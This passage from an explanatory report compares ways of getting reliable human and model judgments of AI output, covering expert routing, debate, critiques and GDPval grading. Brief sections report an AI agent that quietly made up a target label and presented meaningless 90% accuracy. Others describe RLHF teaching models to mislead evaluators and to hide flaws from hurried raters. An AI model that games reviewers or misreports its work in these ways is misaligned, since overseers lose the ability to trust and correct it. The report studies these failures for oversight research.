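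In simulations with 100 items, mixing ratings and comparisons was no better than using comparisons alone when the program chose items at random. Mixing was better when getting the best items right mattered most and the program used cheap ratings to choose which items to compare. In one simulation, where a comparison cost as much as eight ratings, spending the whole budget on either format gave a weighted correlation with the true scores of about 0.6, while splitting it gave over 0.9. Spending anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons worked about equally well.

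That budget would have covered 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than any preference dataset has, and each rating was just a like or a dislike. The gain was smaller with less data. Still, the order makes sense for a team with limited access to professionals. Laypeople or a model could rate all the answers, and professionals could then compare the best ones, provided the first round doesn't throw out good answers for the wrong reasons.

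### Deciding who labels what

Different raters don't have to label the same items. A team could have language models label every pair and send professionals only the pairs the models disagree on.

Suppose several models judge 1,000 pairs of answers about medicines. They all agree on 700 pairs and are right on 90% of those. On the other 300, the majority choice is right 60% of the time. Pharmacists are right on 82% of all pairs and cost $3 a pair.

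| Who labels the pairs | Correct labels | Cost of pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Models only | 810 | $0 |
| Pharmacists label 300 random pairs | 813 | $900 |
| Pharmacists label the 300 disputed pairs | 876 | $900 |
| Pharmacists label everything | 820 | $3,000 |

Having pharmacists label only the disputed pairs works better than having them label everything, because the models are more accurate than the pharmacists on the easy pairs. Even if the disputed pairs are hard for pharmacists too, and they get only 70% of them right, the total is still 840 correct labels.

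He and colleagues tried something similar with remarks from maths tutoring sessions, which six models from different companies sorted into 30 categories. Two education experts then helped improve the instructions the models followed. They did this in three ways, each based on cases where the models disagreed:

| What the experts did | Average time per expert | Best accuracy of the models afterwards |
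|---|---|---|
| Edited new instructions drafted by a model | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Labelled 120 difficult remarks between them and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |

The original instructions gave 53.4%, and the version the experts had revised by hand over six months gave 57.8%. Having the experts label and explain cases worked best, with the largest gains in the categories where the models had disagreed most. The results depended on how the team asked for the experts' knowledge as well as which cases the experts saw.

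The study does not show that choosing disputed cases caused the improvement, because no group of experts labelled randomly chosen remarks for comparison. Practice may also have helped, since the experts had each spent around 300 hours on the project before these short sessions and did the labelling task last. They were also sorting remarks rather than choosing between answers. Separate evidence does support using disagreement to find hard cases. On 825 remarks that the experts had already labelled, three models were generally less accurate when they disagreed more.

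He et al. found that models from different companies disagreed much more than models from the same company. Asking one model to imitate different experts added little variety. A team that wants disagreement to be informative should therefore use models from several companies.

Agreement between models can hide shared errors. In the example, the models agree on the wrong answer for 70 pairs, and no pharmacist would see them. Having pharmacists check a random 70 of the 700 pairs on which the models agree would cost $210, and at their usual accuracy they would find about six errors. If most of these errors concern drug interactions, the team should send pharmacists every pair about drug interactions, whether or not the models agree.

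A workable set of rules might look like this:

| Kind of item | Who should label it |
|---|---|
| A check that software can do, such as whether a cited statute exists | Software |
| Low risk of harm, and models from different companies agree | The models, with professionals checking a random sample |
| Depends on tone, clarity or what users would like | Several lay annotators |
| Depends on specialist knowledge, and the models disagree | A professional |
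| A wrong label could lead to serious harm | A professional, even if the models agree |

When professionals get mostly hard items, their labels become harder to compare with everyone else's. A pharmacist who sees only disputed pairs will disagree with colleagues more often than a layperson who sees only easy ones, so a simple estimate would understate the pharmacist's reliability. The team can avoid this by sending a random set of pairs to every kind of rater and comparing their reliability only on those pairs.

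## Judging specialised outputs that raters cannot fully check

Sending the hardest items to a professional helps only if the professional can judge them. The tasks in GDPval take someone in the occupation an average of seven hours to complete. An accountant with ten minutes to review a large spreadsheet can see that it is tidy but cannot confirm that every formula is right.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed this in people reviewing work they had delegated. They gave 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants were told that the data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up a label from some of the columns and then used the same columns to predict it, so its accuracy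 of about 90% was meaningless. Of the 15 trained models that participants submitted, 11 had this flaw. Participants with more expertise in data science more often questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices tended to review surface features.

When hurried reviewers miss flaws, their labels reward a model for hiding them. Suppose raters compare a plain, sound analysis with a polished one that has a hidden flaw. Those who spot the flaw choose the sound analysis, and the rest choose the polished one. If 20% spot it, the flawed analysis wins 80% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it 1.4 points higher. If the model learns to hide the flaw so well that only 10% spot it, the gap grows to 2.2 points.

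*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training a model on an imperfect reward can make people approve of its answers more often without necessarily making the answers more correct. Evaluators made more mistakes than before the training, and in particular accepted more wrong answers. Training with a better reward improved correctness and misled people far less.

### Showing sources without a verdict

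One remedy is to give raters the material they need to check an output properly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Prolific crowdworkers judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict with a confidence level. One group of raters worked unaided, and nine groups saw different parts or versions of this output.

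The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, so it was less accurate on them than the unaided raters.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
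| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with nothing |

Search results and quotations together raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more where the AI was right, but raters also copied its mistakes, even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. Overall, these raters did no better than the unaided group.

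The team let the AI label the other 1,638 sentences, where it was more confident, and used a majority vote of raters for these 280. Across all the sentences, 89.3% of labels were right with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of the gain from evidence may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, combining the AI's labels with their unaided votes gave 90.3%. Evidence no longer made these raters more accurate, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

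Practice at fact-checking isn't professional training, but this is a reason to doubt that help designed for novices will also suit pharmacists or lawyers.

### Splitting the work into smaller questions

A rater who can't judge a whole report may be able to judge one sentence of it. Professionals also disagree less about smaller questions. In *MKA*, three domain experts independently passed or failed each piece of work on each criterion, and any two of them agreed 99.8% of the time. In GDPval, where professionals judged whole pieces of work, agreement by the same measure was 71%. The criteria may still miss what matters, as the legal rubrics in JudgmentBench did.

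Courts can rule against a defendant who never responds if the claim meets certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had people check these requirements one by one, with or without an AI's recommendations. Assisted reviewers generally did better than both unassisted reviewers and the AI alone. They caught most of the wrong recommendations, and the right ones helped more than the wrong ones hurt.

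Splitting can also take away useful help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared showing people a model's top two answers with asking them smaller questions and showing no model answers. Compared with no help, seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points on items the model had got right and by 5.3 points on items it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. On the items the model had got right, people who answered the smaller questions scored 25.1 points below those who saw the two answers, and about 8 points below people with no help. The paper concludes that splitting carries less risk of over-reliance, which is probably true, but withholding the model's answers would reduce that risk even without splitting.

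Errors also accumulate when raters check an answer claim by claim. A rater who labels each claim correctly 95% of the time will label all the claims in a ten-claim answer correctly only about 60% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. Raters who check only the claims in an answer will also miss omissions, such as a warning it should have included.

### Critiques written by a model

A critique saves raters time by directing their attention, but it also influences their judgement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people used the same AI critique to rate a submission to a machine learning conference. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

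The scores converged, but nobody knows whether they became more accurate. Four people who rely on the same critique also share its mistakes. One participant went back to the manuscript and worried that the critique might be biased, but the AI found nothing wrong with it.

The better-known example is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. According to Jain and colleagues, it beat individual people, but people working with it did not beat CriticGPT alone. They also note that critics that find more faults tend to invent more, so any test of critiques should include answers without faults.

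Having raters record a judgment before they see the critique may also help. Research that Jain and colleagues cite found that committing to an answer first can reduce over-reliance. The team can also see which labels the critique changed.

### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides which is right. Each model is meant to expose the other's errors, so the rater doesn't have to find them alone.

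The best recent evidence comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people without relevant expertise for five experiments on obscure scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. A debate went like this:

1. The participant chose which of two statements was true and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
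2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.
3. The participant read the debate and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one statement, which could be true or false, and the participant could ask it questions. Accuracy in this condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

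The gain from debate is real but smaller than it looks. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, so the group's initial accuracy was below chance. Random guessing would have raised accuracy to 50%, which is over half of the gain. The final scores for debate and consultancy differed by 9 points, and with about 100 people per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points.

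Participants were more reliable when they were very sure after a debate. Judgments made with a confidence of 85 or higher were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A team could accept these labels and send the rest to a professional. Voting in small groups also helped. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, but discussing the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

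Debate sometimes made model judges worse. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. On controversial claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that model judges did better when prompted with personas based on real kinds of people, reaching up to 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The fact-checking study at Google DeepMind also included a one-turn debate, which neither helped nor hurt. The study's raters could search the web, so they may have needed the debaters less.

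### Professionals and lay raters with the same help

None of these experiments gave professionals and lay raters the same help with the same specialised outputs. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) comes closest, using the same measures for non-experts judging art and professionals diagnosing skin conditions.

| | Non-experts, art | Professionals, dermatology |
|---|---|---|
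| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after seeing it | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 67% | 85% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 31% | 10% |

The professionals were better at resisting bad advice, but they also ignored much more of the good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research. The pattern is also consistent with how experts judged research reports, where near-experts deferred to a model more than deep experts did.

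Which group gains more depends on how good the advice is. Suppose that people start out right half of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Let $a$ be the share of cases where the AI is right, $u$ the share of their own errors that people correct after right advice, and $k$ the share of right answers that they keep despite wrong advice. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a\,u - (1-a)(1-k)\big]$$

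With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the non-experts would gain 12 points and the professionals 4. The non-experts would break even with an AI that is right 52% of the time, and the professionals with one that is right 60%. The art and dermatology tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to expertise, so these figures are only a guess at what a proper comparison would show. They suggest that a team should measure both numbers for each kind of rater, because warning professionals against over-reliance could make them ignore even more good advice.

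### Scoring lay raters against professionals' answers

Researchers can test a form of assistance by giving it to lay raters and scoring their answers against those of professionals who took no part in the test. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability on the task lies between the lay raters' and the professionals'. If the assistance brings lay raters up to the professionals' level, it might one day help professionals judge work that is beyond them.

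A high score alone doesn't show that the help worked. In this invented example, the model is right on 85 of 100 questions.

| | 85 questions the model got right | 15 questions it got wrong | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters alone | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| Lay raters who see the model's answer | 95% | 8% | 82% |
| Copying the model every time | 100% | 0% | 85% |

The raters improved from 60% to 82%, but they mostly copied the model and would have scored higher if they had always done so. They also missed almost all of the model's errors, which are what raters are there to catch. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which had people check long GPT-4 answers by searching online, also stresses how hard it is to help someone who already has a mostly reliable answer. A useful test therefore reports the model's score without raters, and gives separate results for the questions the model got wrong.

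The design also works only where professionals know the answers, and the scores on GPQA showed that they often don't. Its results may not carry over to a stronger model, whose wrong answers could be more convincing.

### How companies judge professional work at scale

The standard for judging whole pieces of professional work is still a blind comparison by people in the occupation. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave practitioners a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank, one of them by a professional. The practitioners explained their choices in detail, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly a working year of one person's time if each comparison is done separately.

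Raters may still judge by appearance even when they spend an hour on a comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying against the professionals' work 47.6% of the time. It was particularly strong on layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, mostly its formatting, raised its win rate by 5 points. Good formatting does have value to a client, however. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

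To save time, OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the practitioners 65.7% of the time, while they agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own output more highly. The team excluded 12 tasks that the grader couldn't grade reliably. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for practitioners.

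A gap of 5 points in agreement can hide a larger gap in accuracy. Ignore ties, and suppose that every practitioner picks the better work with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Two practitioners agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.708 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.82$$

If practitioners are each correct 82% of the time, a grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time is correct about 74% of the time, 8 points below the practitioners. A perfect grader would agree with them 82% of the time, so the 70.8% rate at which practitioners agree with each other is not an upper limit for a grader.

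The same arithmetic helps interpret a surprising result from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), where a model judge agreed with individual experts on research reports 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. A perfect judge would have agreed with individual experts 70% of the time. But the study had only ten pairs of reports, and the model's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

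Other checks from 2026 are similarly thin or mixed. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that a small Gemini model matched human experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, which is compatible with a true rate of 55% to 84%. *BenGER* (2026) tested a model judge on answers to German legal problems. The judge passed a statistical test for replacing a reviewer when people had written the answers but failed it when models had, which is a serious problem for judging models.

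Scores on GDPval have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals' work, and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%. When models match or beat professionals this often, comparing the models with each other shows more clearly which is better. Artificial Analysis does this in its own version, GDPval-AA, using language models as judges. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a panel of three judges replaced a single judge in June 2026, and the scale was set so that professionals' work scored about 1,000. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that in the current version, one judge from the panel decides each comparison and the reference point is another model. Using models from three companies as judges reduces favouritism toward any one of them, but not a shared bias towards what the crowd likes.

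In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, models grade facts and requirements as pass or fail, but judge depth of analysis and presentation by comparing two submissions. The pass-or-fail judges are not given the source files that a submission cites. They are told to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, so an invented citation in the right form could pass.

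In the company's legal test, one model lists statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second model re-examines each one sceptically. A single serious false statement reduces the score for the whole task to zero. However, this check doesn't cover statutes or case law, so it would miss the citations of non-existent statutes that examiners found in the model-written Polish judgments.

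### Dividing up an answer about a drug interaction

A person who takes warfarin asks again about ibuprofen for a headache, and this time the answer is longer and includes a source:

"It's better not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, because together they raise your risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is the usual alternative, up to 4 g a day [link to a health service page]. Your clinic should know if you need it for more than a few days, because regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. Black stools or a nosebleed that won't stop need urgent medical help."

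The judgment could be divided like this:

| Question | Who answers it | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link work, and is the quoted figure on the page? | Software | Pass or fail |
| Does a database list interactions between warfarin and the two painkillers? | Software | The database entries, for the pharmacist to read |
| Does the linked page support the claim about the dose? | Two lay annotators, who see the passage but no verdict | Supported, contradicted or can't tell |
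| Is it clear what to take and when to get help? | The same lay annotators | They write down what they would do, then rate clarity from 1 to 5 |
| Is anything wrong or missing for someone on warfarin? | A pharmacist, who sees the whole conversation | Marked errors, each with a severity |
| Is the answer safe to give? | The same pharmacist | The probability that most of a panel of pharmacists would call it safe |
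| Which of two safe answers is better? | Lay annotators for clarity, a pharmacist for the advice | Comparison |

A pharmacist is still needed to judge the dose. Software can find "4 g" on the page, and a lay annotator can confirm that it is the usual maximum for adults, but a pharmacist may think it too much for a frail person on warfarin who takes that much every day.

The pharmacist should mark errors before opening the database entries, and can then add to the list. The team keeps both versions of the list, which shows how often the pharmacist found an error only after checking the database. Asking lay annotators what they would do reveals more than a clarity rating alone, since someone who writes "paracetamol every day until it stops" has misread the answer, even if they rate it 5.

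An answer that the pharmacist calls unsafe should fail however clear it is, and only safe answers should go on to the comparison. If the parts were simply added up, a friendly tone could make up for a dangerous dose.

Suppose a pharmacist earning $90 an hour spends 8 minutes on each answer before the final comparison, at a cost of $12. If the software and two lay annotators take over their parts of this work, the pharmacist might need 3 minutes ($4.50) and the annotators 4 minutes each at $15 an hour ($2 in total). The cost per answer would fall to $6.50, plus a little for the software. Adding a second pharmacist would raise it to $11, still less than having one pharmacist do all the work.

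These times are invented. The team should test the arrangement with planted errors before relying on it. Some errors should fall within one part, such as a dead link or a page that gives a different dose. Others should appear only when someone reads everything together. For example, the answer might recommend the full dose of paracetamol to a user who mentioned liver disease in passing. Every claim in that answer would match its source. If pharmacists miss that error more often with 3 minutes than with 8, the team should restore the 8 minutes.
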